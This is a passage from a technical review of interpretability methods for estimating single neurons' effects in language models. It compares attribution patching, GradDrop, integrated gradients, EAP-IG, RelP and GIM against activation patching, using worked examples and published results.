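GradDrop adds a fixed share of the indirect effect that had been offsetting the direct one, which brings the estimate in the example to $0.01 + 0.99/11 = 0.10$. The share is smaller in deeper models. In Pythia-12B, which has 36 layers, the same neuron's estimate would be only $0.01 + 0.99/35 \approx 0.04$. That might still be enough, because a neuron only has to rank high enough for a researcher to check it.

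The method needs one extra backward pass per layer, though reusing intermediate results can nearly halve this.

### The three neurons in Pythia-12B

Kramár and colleagues tested GradDrop on neurons by comparing true and estimated ranks on the city pair in Pythia-12B. GradDrop corrected three large misses there. To check that cancellation had caused these misses, they computed a direct-effect ratio for each of the three neurons, which is the size of the neuron's direct effect divided by the size of its total effect.

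A ratio well above 1 means that the indirect effect must offset most of the direct one. The median ratio among all neurons with any direct effect was 0.77, but two of the three neurons had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2. The neuron in the worked example has a ratio of 5, close to the lower of these two.

The ratios also suggest that a small error could have hidden these neurons. A neuron with a ratio of 5.35 has an indirect effect 4.35 times as large as its total effect if the total and direct effects have the same sign, and 6.35 times as large if they have opposite signs. An error of 16% to 23% in the indirect effect is then enough to bring the estimated total to zero. For the neuron with a ratio of 12.2, an error of 8% to 9% is enough. Errors of that size seem plausible for a straight-line approximation through several layers.

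The third neuron had a ratio of 0, which means it had no direct effect. The median ratio over all neurons is also 0, because the model predicts the country at the last of the prompt's seven tokens, and a neuron at any of the first six can influence that prediction only through later attention heads. Since the third neuron had no direct effect to offset its indirect effect, cancellation between the two can't explain why the plain estimate ranked it too low.

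A broader version of the explanation still could. Kramár and colleagues' analysis of GradDrop treats the gradient as a sum over many routes, each passing through a different set of later layers, and any two routes can offset each other. Suppose a neuron has no direct effect but has an effect of 1.0 through one later layer and −0.8 through another, and the gradient again estimates the second effect as −0.99. The plain estimate is again 0.01. Removing either of the two layers leaves an absolute estimate of about 1, so GradDrop gives $(0.99 + 1.00 + 9 \times 0.01)/11 \approx 0.19$.

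This case also shows why GradDrop takes absolute values. Removing one layer leaves 1.00, and removing the other leaves −0.99. If the method averaged the signed numbers, they would nearly cancel again, leaving about 0.01.

The direct-effect ratio can neither support nor refute the cancellation account for the third neuron. The remaining evidence is that GradDrop moved the neuron up the ranking. A large increase requires estimated routes with opposite signs, but it doesn't prove that cancellation caused the miss. The neuron's true effect could run mainly through a saturated head that contributes almost nothing to any gradient, while GradDrop raises the neuron's estimate because two unrelated routes have opposite signs. Measuring the neuron's effect along each route separately would distinguish these explanations.

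The evidence for the other two neurons is stronger, but they are only two neurons on one prompt pair, and they were chosen because GradDrop helped them. A median ratio of 0.77 also doesn't show how many neurons with ratios above 5 the plain estimate ranked correctly, so we can't tell how often strong cancellation leads to a miss.

### When GradDrop raises the wrong neurons

If the indirect effect in the worked example really were −0.99, the true effect would be 0.01 and the plain estimate would be correct. The gradients would not change, so GradDrop would still give 0.10, which is ten times too high. The method can't distinguish a large neuron hidden by an error from a small neuron whose routes really do offset each other, so it moves both up the list.

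Overestimating a small neuron is the less harmful error, because checking will expose it. But each check takes a forward pass, and too many overestimates can mean that checking stops before it reaches a large neuron. Kramár and colleagues therefore wanted GradDrop to raise estimates affected by cancellation without raising many others, and they argue that it usually does.

They observe that most layers have little to do with any particular neuron's effect, so removing one of these layers leaves the plain estimate unchanged. If $k$ later layers matter, GradDrop's estimate is at least $(L-k-1)/(L-1)$ times the plain one. With 12 layers, three of which matter, this is 73%, so GradDrop can't easily lower an estimate enough to miss a neuron that the plain estimate catches.

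A large increase requires a lot of cancellation. Under the simplified formula for 12 layers, the estimate triples only if the indirect effect is 22 times as large as the plain estimate. Kramár and colleagues judge, from intuition rather than measurement, that increases of more than about three times are possible but unlikely for a typical neuron. With millions of neurons in the list, even a small proportion of inflated estimates could add thousands of checks. In their experiments, however, GradDrop either reduced the number of misses or left it unchanged.

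GradDrop also doesn't correct for saturation. Suppose a neuron's only route to the output runs through one later layer, where a saturated function reduces a true effect of 0.498 to an estimate of 0.015. The backward pass that drops that layer gives zero, as does the one that drops the neuron's own layer. The other ten passes give 0.015 each, so GradDrop's estimate is about 0.014, slightly worse than the estimate without GradDrop. The query-key fix doesn't change neuron estimates, so AtP\* has no remedy for a neuron that feeds a saturated function later in the model.

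Zhang and Wang make a related but broader criticism, that AtP\* relies on local information about a component and misses how the rest of the network responds. This fits the query-key fix well, since that fix recomputes only the next step after a query or key. It fits GradDrop less well, since GradDrop works on routes through all the later layers, but GradDrop does not make the gradient along each route any more accurate.

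### What GradDrop adds in practice

GradDrop matters less when estimates are averaged over prompts. In the earlier example of a neuron that cancellation hides on 20 of 100 prompt pairs, even a perfect correction would raise the average estimate only from 0.4 to 0.5, which may barely change the neuron's rank. On any one of those 20 pairs, the same correction could move the neuron from the bottom of the list to the top.

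Many neuron studies work with averages of this kind. For instance, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses plain attribution patching to find the neurons that support each of several tasks, and sums each neuron's scores over all the examples of a task. It scores neurons only at the last token before the answer. Neurons there connect directly to the output, so their direct and indirect effects can cancel, but summing over examples should make an occasional bad estimate less damaging.

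Single prompts are where GradDrop should help most, and Zhang and colleagues tested it there on the same Gemma-2-9B neurons as before, again with 30 prompts and three layers for each task. They ranked the neurons in each layer with GradDrop, measured the top 256 exactly, and kept the plain estimate for the rest. They compared this with checking neurons in the order of the plain estimate. The total error that remained, as a share of the layer's total effect, was almost the same:

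| Task | Checked in plain order | Checked in GradDrop order |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 1.292% | 1.286% |
| Facts | 1.725% | 1.721% |
| Verb agreement | 0.909% | 0.898% |

These differences in total error are too small to leave much room for an important recovery, although a small improvement could in principle hide one because total error isn't a count of missed neurons. A neuron with 100 times the average effect accounts for about 0.7% of its layer's total. If GradDrop had found one such neuron, with a plain estimate of zero, in just one of the 90 combinations of prompt and layer, that alone would have lowered the average error by about 0.008 percentage points, which is more than the whole improvement on names or facts.

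The comparison is inexact because Zhang and colleagues set the number of checks in plain order by running time, so it wasn't always 256. The figures also show only net changes, so GradDrop may have found some large neurons while pushing others out of the top 256. But the plain ranking with checking already found nearly all of the ten largest neurons in each layer on the same three tasks, so GradDrop probably had few large neurons left to recover.

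## The view that the gradient should be averaged along a path

AtP\* corrects for saturation and cancellation separately. Supporters of integrated gradients trace both problems to the same mistake, assuming that the slope at the clean activation stays constant all the way to the contrasting one. They instead average the slope at several points between the two activations.

A common way to measure a patch's effect is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the patched model's output probabilities and the unpatched model's. Before the patch, the divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is also zero. Attribution patching uses the gradient only at that point, so it estimates every neuron's effect as zero. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, point out this problem and note that the gradient is no longer zero at points between the two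 prompts.

### The exact integral for one neuron

Suppose one neuron moves steadily from its clean activation $a$ to its contrasting activation $a + \delta$, while the clean prompt stays in place and everything downstream recomputes. Its integrated gradient is the change in activation times the average slope along the way:

$$\text{IG} = \delta \int_0^1 M'(a + t\delta)\,dt = M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \Delta.$$

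The second equality holds by the fundamental theorem of calculus, because integrating the metric's gradient along the path gives the total change in the metric. The exact integral therefore equals the true effect, however sharply the metric bends along the path. This removes errors from cancellation as well as from saturation. In the earlier example, the clean gradient gave an estimate of −0.99 for a neuron's indirect effect, which was really −0.8. Averaging the gradient over the whole path gives −0.8, so the total effect comes out at 0.2 without removing any layers from the backward pass.

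In practice a researcher can take the gradient at only a few points. A simple scheme cuts the path into equal parts and uses the middle of each. For the logistic example, where the activation moves from 6 to 0 and the true effect is −0.498, the results are:

| Gradient taken at | Estimate | Share of the true effect |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (the clean value) | −0.015 | 3% |
| 3 | −0.271 | 54% |
| 4.5 and 1.5 | −0.480 | 96% |
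| 5.25, 3.75, 2.25 and 0.75 | −0.498 | 100% |

Even the single gradient at 3 might lift this neuron high enough in the ranking for someone to check it.

Each neuron, however, needs its own path. To get the gradient at 3, the researcher has to run the model with this neuron at 3 and all the others free to take their usual values. That run doesn't supply the halfway gradient for any other neuron. It also takes a forward and a backward pass, whereas a single forward pass with the neuron at 0 would measure the effect exactly. For one neuron and one metric, then, integrating along the neuron's own path is a slower way to get the result of activation patching. It is more useful as a standard for estimates that take less compute.

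Zhang and Wang analyse patching in this form, with one component moving and the rest fixed, and report that their curvature-based correction matches or beats integrated gradients with less computation. The best-known use of integrated gradients on neurons also defines the score for one neuron at a time. In 2022, Dai and colleagues looked for "knowledge neurons", which store particular facts, in an early language model called BERT. They scored a neuron by raising its activation from zero to its normal value and integrating the gradient of the correct answer's probability. With enough points along the path, this score equals the drop in that probability when the neuron is set to zero. Suppressing the highest-scoring neurons made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

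### Moving everything at once

Most methods called integrated gradients move all the neurons together, so they don't need a separate path for each one. They blend the token embeddings (the vectors that encode the input tokens) of the two prompts, run the model on several blends, and backpropagate from each. Each backward pass gives gradients for all neurons, so the same set of runs is enough for every neuron in the model.

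Let $a_i(t)$ be the activation of neuron $i$ when the input is a fraction $t$ of the way to the contrasting prompt. The neuron's score along this joint path is

$$C_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i}(t)\,\frac{da_i}{dt}\,dt.$$

The formula looks like the earlier one, but the gradient at each point now reflects a model in which every other neuron has moved as well. Even with infinitely many points, the score need not equal the neuron's true effect. Suppose the metric depends on two neurons in the same layer, A and B, which change at a steady rate:

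| Metric | Change from clean to contrasting prompt | True effect of A | Plain estimate | Joint-path score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A × B | Both fall from 1 to 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| A + B − A × B | Both fall from 1 to 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| A × B | A falls from 1 to 0, B from 1 to −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The plain estimate is exact in every row because the metric is linear in A when B is fixed. The joint path gives a different number each time. It splits the credit between the neurons when both are necessary, and also gives each of them half when either is enough. In the second case, a researcher may well prefer half to the true effect of zero. The last row is more worrying, because A's gradient changes sign halfway along the path when B does. The two halves cancel, so the joint path misses a neuron with a large effect that the plain gradient would have ranked correctly.

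### What joint paths have found

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) introduced the joint-path score for hidden units in *How Important Is a Neuron?* and called it conductance. They compared it with the gradient times the activation on Inception, an image classifier. For each of 100 images, they took the ten filters that each method ranked highest, removed them one at a time, and compared the drop in the predicted label's score with the filter's importance. Conductance had a correlation of 0.79 with the measured drops, and the gradient times the activation had a correlation of 0.92.

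Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that this test artificially favours the gradient, because removing one filter is much like taking a discrete derivative. That is a fair defence if the goal is to divide credit for a prediction. But removing units one at a time is the right test for finding those with large individual effects, and the simpler method did better on it. The comparison covered only filters that had already ranked highly, so it can't show whether either method missed any units.

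Conductance did better in their other test, which trained classifiers on a few selected filters. Classifiers using five filters chosen by conductance averaged 69% accuracy over four sets of image labels, against 57% for five chosen by the gradient times the activation. With twenty filters, the accuracies were 88% and 84%. This suggests that conductance is good at finding filters that carry information about a class, which is not the same as measuring how much the output depends on each filter.

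Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that conductance is an ordinary path integral over a hidden layer's activations. To compute it, one multiplies the gradient at each step by the neuron's change since the last step, then adds up the products. On a classifier of handwritten digits, they replaced the 10% of neurons in a layer that had changed most from a blank image, and compared the change in output with the sum of those neurons' scores. In the first convolutional layer, the average error was 457.9 for the path method and 457.3 for one gradient times the change. In the second, the errors were 255.5 and 255.3, and using 100 steps instead of 10 made no improvement.

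They warn against generalising from this near-tie because they read the output before the softmax to avoid saturation, the problem that path methods are meant to solve. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) later applied the same method to language models that rank search results.

For language-model circuits, the standard joint-path method is EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues designed for edges. It blends the input embeddings, averages the gradient over five blends and multiplies by the component's total change in activation:

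$$\hat{\Delta}_i = (a_i' - a_i)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i}\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right),$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the embeddings of the clean and contrasting prompts. This is not quite conductance, because it ignores when the activation changes. Suppose a neuron makes its whole change in the first half of the path, while its gradient is zero until the second half. Its conductance is zero, but EAP-IG gives it a sizeable score.

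Hanna and colleagues judged EAP-IG by whether it finds faithful circuits, meaning sets of edges that preserve the model's behaviour when every other edge carries contrasting activations. On six tasks in GPT-2 Small, its circuits were at least as faithful as those from the plain estimate. The clearest gain was on subject-verb agreement, where the plain estimate's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges. The model depended on the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP, which the plain estimate ranked too low and EAP-IG scored highly. Path averaging is supposed to prevent an estimate from missing important components in this way, though this case involved a whole MLP and not a neuron.

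Although EAP-IG improved faithfulness, its scores were not better estimates of the true effects by every measure. Their correlation with activation patching was above 0.8 on every task, and always higher than the plain estimate's. But their total error was not consistently lower, and they ranked the full set of 32,491 edges significantly worse. EAP-IG's top choices overlapped more with those of activation patching only among roughly the first 50 edges. These results are compatible because the correlation depends heavily on a few large values, while a ranking of every edge depends mostly on thousands of tiny ones. The method is therefore more useful for choosing a short list of edges to check than for finding missed components further down the ranking.

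A simple baseline raises doubts about how much the path contributes. Hanna and colleagues averaged two gradients, one on the clean prompt and one on the contrasting prompt, and EAP-IG beat this baseline only on subject-verb agreement. On the other five tasks, adding the gradient on the contrasting prompt seems to have been enough.

*Sparse Feature Circuits*, a 2024 paper by Marks and colleagues, used a path between the two extremes. In the version that Hanna and colleagues describe, the method moves the outputs of one attention or MLP sublayer at a time, in several steps, before going on to the next. Earlier layers keep their clean values, so a neuron's gradient no longer reflects changes upstream. But neurons in the same sublayer still move together, so A and B in the table above would get the same joint-path scores. Hanna and colleagues found that the method's circuits were about as faithful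 as EAP-IG's, but the computation it requires grows with the model's depth.

In a third variant, *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) replace the straight path with steps that bring the model's output closer to its contrasting output as fast as possible. They plotted the gradient along the straight path for one edge, found it close to zero over the first and last fifths, and argue that points there are wasted. On a name-completion task, with 97.5% of edges removed, the EAP-GP circuit scored 80.1% for faithfulness, against 62.4% for EAP-IG and 56.9% for the plain estimate. On a task of predicting a later year, all three scored above 96%. The paper defines the path for one edge at a time, but scoring all of GPT-2 Small's edges took under four minutes, which suggests that the edges share one path.

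The diagnosis by Zhang, Dong and colleagues applies more to coarse sampling than to the integral. The metric doesn't change along a flat stretch, so the exact average has to include the zero gradients there. They still multiply the average gradient on their new route by the full change in activation, so a route that favours steep regions can inflate the result. In the logistic example, sampling only between 3 and 0 would give about −0.91, nearly twice the true effect. The method may still rank neurons well, but its scores no longer estimate what activation patching would measure.

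### The gradient at the midpoint

If a researcher can afford only one gradient, the best place for it is usually halfway. Let $m = a + \delta/2$ and expand the metric around $m$ instead of around $a$. The two ends of the path are equally far from $m$, so the second-order terms cancel:

$$\Delta = M'(m)\,\delta + \tfrac{1}{24}M'''(m)\,\delta^3 + \dots$$

The error now shrinks with the cube of the change, while the plain estimate's error shrinks with the square. *Whose Effect Is It?* proves this for patches that replace a model's whole state at one location.

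It also compares the midpoint gradient with the average of the gradients at the two ends. Any study that runs attribution patching on each prompt pair in both directions already computes both end gradients, because it starts once from each end. For small changes, the error from using the midpoint should be half the size of the error from averaging the ends, and have the opposite sign. A weighted average of two thirds midpoint and one third end average should therefore cancel most of both errors.

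In measurements that used the final state before the output in thirteen models, the two errors had opposite signs in 880 of the 882 cases where neither was zero. Their median ratio was −0.52, close to the predicted −0.5. The midpoint estimate was typically within 4% of the true effect.

These conditions are favourable because only the final normalisation and the conversion to logits come after that state. In the logistic example, the change is too large for the theory to hold. The midpoint gives −0.271 and the average of the two ends gives −0.757, with errors of almost the same size. The recommended weighted average gives −0.433. The two midpoints in the earlier table give −0.480, which is more accurate and takes one fewer gradient.

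The relation between the errors also doesn't hold for single neurons. Replacing the whole final state makes the output identical to the other prompt's, so patching in either direction follows the same curve. Patching one neuron leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged, so swapping the prompts' roles puts the neuron in a different run of the model, where it follows a different curve. The expansion above still holds for each neuron, but only at that neuron's own midpoint, which takes a separate run to reach.

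### The axiomatic argument

The case for integrated gradients doesn't rest only on accuracy. Its original supporters wrote down properties that any fair measure of importance should have and showed that path integrals have them. Dhamdhere and colleagues carry several over to conductance:

- **Completeness.** The scores of all units in a layer add up to the total change in the output.
- **Linearity.** If the output is a weighted sum of hidden units, each unit's score is its weight times its change.
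- **Insensitivity.** A unit scores zero if varying it doesn't affect the output, or if varying the input doesn't affect the unit.

The plain gradient lacks completeness, meaning that its scores need not add up to the change in the output. In one example, a single unit is responsible for the output's entire rise from 0 to 1, but the gradient gives it a score of zero because of saturation. Conductance, which integrates the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input, gives the unit a score of 1.

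A stronger version of the argument is that integrated gradients is the only acceptable method. Only path integrals and averages of them satisfy the usual axioms. If the scores must also stay consistent when the same activations are described in rotated coordinates, only the integral along the straight line qualifies.

This supports some of the methods above better than others. The straight line runs through the activations of the layer under study, as in Marks and colleagues' method. When the input moves in a straight line instead, the nonlinear functions between the input and a hidden layer make that layer's activations follow a curve, so Dhamdhere and colleagues say they have no proof that conductance is uniquely right. The rotation requirement is also less natural for neurons, because an MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes the neuron coordinates special.

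More fundamentally, completeness can conflict with matching each neuron's true effect. In the first row of the table for A and B, each neuron has a true effect of −1, but replacing both changes the metric by −1, not −2. In the second row, the true effects add up to 0, but replacing both changes the metric by −1. When neurons interact like this, no set of scores can both match the individual effects and add up to the combined effect. A researcher who insists on completeness is therefore estimating a different quantity from the one activation patching measures, and can't cite the axiom as evidence that the plain gradient estimates the true effect badly.

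### Baselines, blended activations and unstable results

Integrated gradients needs a starting point, and critics object that there is no principled way to choose one. Image studies often use a black image, and Dai and colleagues started from zero. Hanna and colleagues cite advice against replacing activations with zero, which can push a model outside its normal range and break it even when the replaced component is unimportant. The objection is weaker when the starting point comes from a contrasting prompt, because measuring the true effect by activation patching already requires the same choice.

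The choice of path is a more serious problem for joint methods. A single neuron's value varies along only one dimension, so any path between the same two values gives the same integral. With many neurons, the order and speed at which their values change can alter every score. Hanna and colleagues compared their method, which blends the input, with one that moves all the components' outputs towards their contrasting values at once. Blending the input gave more faithful circuits on every task except name completion.

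Joint paths also depend on activations that the model never normally produces. The midpoint between the embeddings of "Barcelona" and "Beijing" does not represent a city, and the model's gradient there may have little to do with how it recalls either country. Activation patching also mixes two prompts, but it changes one component and leaves everything upstream unchanged. For a single neuron, unusual behaviour in the middle of the path does not affect the exact integral, which depends only on the two endpoints, but it can distort an estimate from two or three points. On a joint path, it can distort even the exact scores by shifting credit from one neuron to another.

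The choice of points along the path also affects the estimate. Hanna and colleagues' formula includes the clean prompt among its five points and leaves out the contrasting one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the same name for the method but includes the contrasting prompt instead. Applied to the logistic example with five points, the first version gives −0.35 and the second −0.65, on either side of the true −0.498. Using the midpoint of each interval would avoid most of this error without requiring more gradient evaluations.

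Using more points doesn't reliably help, either. Hanna and colleagues found that two points gave unfaithful circuits on one task, but that any larger number worked about equally well, even numbers far below the 20 to 300 usually recommended for an accurate integral. They suspect that faithful circuits may not require an accurate integral. For *EAP-GP*, faithfulness sometimes fell when the number of steps went above five. Zhang, Dong and colleagues attribute this partly to unstable gradients near the end of the path. Zhang and Wang also cite work by Méloux and colleagues that documents instability when prompts and settings vary. A neuron that appears only under one choice of path or step count therefore needs a direct check by activation patching before it becomes part of an explanation.

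## The view that the backward pass should follow different rules

Path averaging takes gradients at several points. Other methods run the backward pass once but change the derivatives it uses for the model's nonlinear steps. The forward pass stays the same, so the model's activations and output do too. These methods change only the number that multiplies each neuron's change in activation.

Using different rules in the backward pass can't improve the estimate for very small changes, because the ordinary gradient is already the exact derivative. A new rule can be more accurate when a patch is large enough that the slope changes between the original and patched values. It can also help researchers measure something other than the effect of patching one neuron alone.

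### Holding the normalisation denominator fixed

Normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. A patch that changes the stream usually changes this denominator too, and the ordinary gradient accounts for that. The simplest new rule treats the denominator as a constant during the backward pass.

Kramár and colleagues report that Nanda recommended this for large patches, such as replacing the whole residual stream. The clean and contrasting streams tend to be about equally long but may point in quite different directions. The true denominator then barely changes, but the ordinary gradient can be far off because it describes only tiny moves away from the clean stream.

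Kramár and colleagues analysed a toy model that does nothing except divide a vector by its length. If the clean stream is (1, 0), their formulas give these errors:

| Stream after the patch | Correct output | Error of the ordinary gradient | Error with a fixed denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1), a small addition at right angles | (0.995, 0.100) | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| (1.1, 0), a small addition in the same direction | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.1 |
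| (0, 1), the same length in a new direction | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, normalisation cancels the addition. The ordinary gradient correctly predicts no change in the output, but the fixed denominator predicts a change. In the third row, the ordinary gradient predicts (1, 1), while the fixed denominator gives the exact answer.

Apart from some unusual cases, the fixed denominator is always more accurate when the old and new streams are more than 60 degrees apart, and often less accurate when the angle is smaller. A single neuron rarely turns the stream that far, so Kramár and colleagues expected the rule to be generally unhelpful for almost all the components they studied, including neurons. They didn't test it on a real model.

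### Relevance patching, rule by rule

Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, apply similar rules to the other nonlinear steps. Their method, relevance patching, borrows from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for explaining a network's output. That technique starts with the output as a fixed total and works backwards, dividing the total among the inputs of each layer in turn. RelP uses the resulting coefficient, $\rho$, in place of the gradient:

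$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{RelP}} = \rho\,(a' - a).$$

It takes no more passes than attribution patching. Most of its rules treat part of an operation as a constant:

| Step | What it computes | What the backward pass holds constant |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | The stream divided by its size | The size |
| GELU or SiLU | The input times a factor between 0 and 1 | The factor |
| Attention | A weighted sum of values | The weights |
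| Gate in an MLP | The product of two numbers | Half of the product |
| Matrix multiplication | A weighted sum with fixed weights | Nothing |

These rules are meant to preserve the total of the scores. With the ordinary gradient, normalisation can make that total zero. Doubling the whole stream leaves the normalised result unchanged, so multiplying each entry of the stream by its gradient and adding the products gives zero. Treating the denominator as a constant in the backward pass avoids this. But preserving the total doesn't ensure that each neuron's score matches its true effect, and the completeness axiom for integrated gradients has the same limitation.

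The rule for activation functions replaces the slope at the current point with the slope of a line from zero to that point. If a patch moves a later GELU neuron's pre-activation from 2 to 0, the neuron's output falls by 1.95. The rule predicts exactly this, while the ordinary gradient predicts a fall of 2.17. But if the patch moves the pre-activation from −4 to 2, the output rises by 1.95 and the rule predicts a rise of only 0.0002. So the rule doesn't correct the estimate for a neuron whose main effect is to switch on a later neuron that is off on the clean prompt.

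The rule for gates corrects a kind of double counting. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with the product of $4X$ and $5X$. When $X$ is 3, the product is 180, so setting $X$ to zero lowers it by 180. Multiplying the gradient by the change in $X$ estimates a drop of 360, because it counts the full change once through each factor. Halving the gradient gives the correct drop of 180.

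Halving is wrong for small changes, though. If $X$ falls from 3 to 2.9, the product falls by 11.8, while the ordinary gradient predicts 12 and the halved one predicts 6. Halving is also wrong if a neuron affects only one of the two factors, and Edin and colleagues concede that it is too coarse when a component affects one factor more than the other. Repeated halving removes seven eighths of the estimate for a route through three gated MLPs, so the rule can make a neuron that acts through later MLPs rank below one that writes directly to the output.

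The attention rule is the one that could most clearly cause misses, because holding the attention weights constant removes every route that runs through a query or a key. In the earlier example of a neuron that lowers the score of a saturated head, the ordinary gradient captured about 3% of the change in attention weight, but this rule captures none. Edin and colleagues object that the rule may discard crucial information. The rule could also reveal some hidden neurons, much as GradDrop does, if the route it removes was cancelling the rest of a neuron's estimate. Jafari and colleagues list the attention rule but did not use it in their experiments.

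### How closely RelP matches activation patching

Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching with activation patching in eight models, on 100 prompt pairs that ask the model to complete a sentence with the right name. The metric was the difference between two logits. They patched the residual stream and the outputs of whole attention and MLP layers. Five of the models show the range of correlations with the true effects:

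| Model | MLP outputs, plain | MLP outputs, RelP | Attention outputs, plain | Attention outputs, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 |

RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and component type, all except attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. The GPT-2 and Pythia models have no gates, so only the rules for normalisation and activation functions differed from ordinary backpropagation. These two rules therefore account for the whole improvement in those models, including the rise from 0.006 to 0.956, but the results don't separate their contributions.

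These results are much weaker evidence about neurons, because replacing the output of a whole MLP is a far larger change than replacing the activation of one neuron. Nanda had found that in GPT-2 Small the estimate was poor for the first MLP, which acts much like an extension of the token embeddings, but good for the outputs of the other layers. A bad estimate for one MLP could be enough to bring the correlation close to zero. Jafari and colleagues' plots for GPT-2 Small show a marked improvement at the first MLP, which fits this explanation.

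### Tracing circuits made of single neurons

The main evidence that RelP works for neurons comes from Arora and colleagues. They searched Llama 3.1 8B for a small set of MLP neurons that could make verbs agree with their subjects. For each of four sentence types, they scored the neurons on 300 prompt pairs, kept the highest-scoring ones, and tested them on 40 new pairs. In one test, they set all the other neurons to their average activations to see whether the chosen ones could preserve the behaviour. In another, they set the chosen neurons to their averages to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

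When neurons were ranked by integrated gradients, with ten backward passes, the circuits had to be somewhat larger than those built from sparse autoencoder features. Ranking the neurons by RelP instead, with one backward pass, closed this gap, and about 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect results on both tests.

Jafari and colleagues had needed roughly 1,500 neurons to explain half of a similar behaviour in Pythia-70M, a much smaller model. The definition of a neuron may account for part of the difference. Arora and colleagues note that earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders used entries of the MLP's output vector, after the second matrix multiplication. They used post-activations instead, and in their experiments the resulting circuits were about a hundred times smaller than those built from output entries.

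Arora and colleagues chose RelP because integrated gradients needed more computation and, according to earlier work, was noisy in deep models. RelP also gave better circuits in almost every setting they tried. They used all the rules in the table above, including the one that holds attention weights constant. They ran their final tests on the original model, so the altered derivatives could affect which neurons they selected but not how well those neurons performed.

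This is good evidence that RelP finds neurons that work well as a group, but a group test can't show whether the ranking left out a neuron with a large effect. The main comparison was with integrated gradients, so it doesn't show whether RelP recovers neurons that plain attribution patching misses.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* offers a further check by comparing RelP with integrated gradients in Pythia-1B. The two methods share 44 of their top 50 neurons, and all 18 neurons in the final circuit rank in the top 35 under both. This agreement is reassuring, but the candidates for the circuit came from a RelP ranking, so a neuron that RelP ranked too low could not appear in it. The paper also acknowledges that one choice in its version of RelP underweights neurons whose contributions depend on later MLPs, though the alternative can credit an earlier neuron and a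 later one for the same effect.

*ADAG* (2026), a pipeline for describing circuits automatically, builds on these rankings. It scores neurons with the method of Arora and colleagues, keeps only those above a threshold, groups them, and generates a description of each group in ordinary language. A neuron below the threshold gets no description, even if its true effect is large.

### How softmax redistribution hides an effect

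Edin and colleagues start from a different problem, which they call attention self-repair. Suppose an attention head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If a researcher suppresses the score of either the first or the second position, the softmax moves that position's weight to the other, and the output is still 1. The output changes only when both scores fall together.

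The gradient is zero here too. Let $w_k$ be the weight on position $k$ and $g_k$ the gradient of the metric with respect to that weight. The gradient with respect to the score $s_j$ is then

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial s_j} = w_j \sum_k w_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

Each term is zero if the other position has no weight or has the same influence on the metric. Edin and colleagues prove that the gradient must be small whenever all positions with substantial weight have the same influence.

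For a single score, this isn't an error, because activation patching would also find little or no effect. It becomes an error when one neuron moves several scores at once, for example by changing the query that the head compares with every key. Suppose the three scores are 6, 6 and 0, the values are again 1, 1 and 0, and the metric is the head's output:

| Change in the scores | True effect | Ordinary gradient | Gradient at temperature 2 |
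|---|---|---|---|
| Both large scores fall by 6 | −0.332 | −0.007 | −0.071 |
| Only one of them falls by 6 | −0.001 | −0.004 | −0.036 |

In the first row, the ordinary gradient captures about 2% of the true effect because of the same saturation problem as before, except that two positions now share the weight.

The last column shows the remedy that Edin and colleagues propose, a temperature-adjusted softmax gradient. During the backward pass, the method divides the scores by a temperature of 2 before computing the softmax and its derivatives. This spreads the weights more evenly, so the gradient no longer vanishes. In the first row, the estimate becomes about ten times as large but is still only a fifth of the true effect. In the second row, the adjustment makes a negligible effect look about 29 times too large.

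The remedy is therefore useful for neurons that change several interacting scores together. Edin and colleagues assume that every patch does this, though they call the assumption naive. They explain that it is hard to work out which later scores an early-layer component will change, because the number of possible routes grows exponentially with depth.

The full method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), combines the temperature adjustment with treating the normalisation denominator as a constant and halving the gradient at certain multiplications. These are the products of queries and keys, of attention weights and values, and of the two branches of a gated MLP. GIM keeps the gradient paths through queries and keys, which the attention rule in RelP removes.

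Removing a component often makes the residual stream shorter, so normalisation amplifies what remains and makes up for some of the loss. The ordinary gradient includes this compensation, as an estimate of the true effect should. Edin and colleagues fix the denominator partly to exclude this compensation, because they want to know how much a component matters before the rest of the model adjusts.

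They found self-repair in every input they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 instances per input, depending on the model and dataset. The count depends on thresholds they chose and covers only the most important 1% of attention weights. It shows that self-repair is common, but it doesn't measure how often self-repair hides a neuron's effect.

The temperature adjustment also seems to contribute less than the two older rules. Edin and colleagues removed one rule at a time while scoring input words, a task that uses the same gradients but takes less computation. On yes-or-no questions in Gemma-2 2B, the full method scored 0.59 on a measure of how much the prediction depends on the highest-ranked words. The score was 0.53 without the temperature adjustment, 0.37 without the fixed denominator, and 0.09 without the halving.

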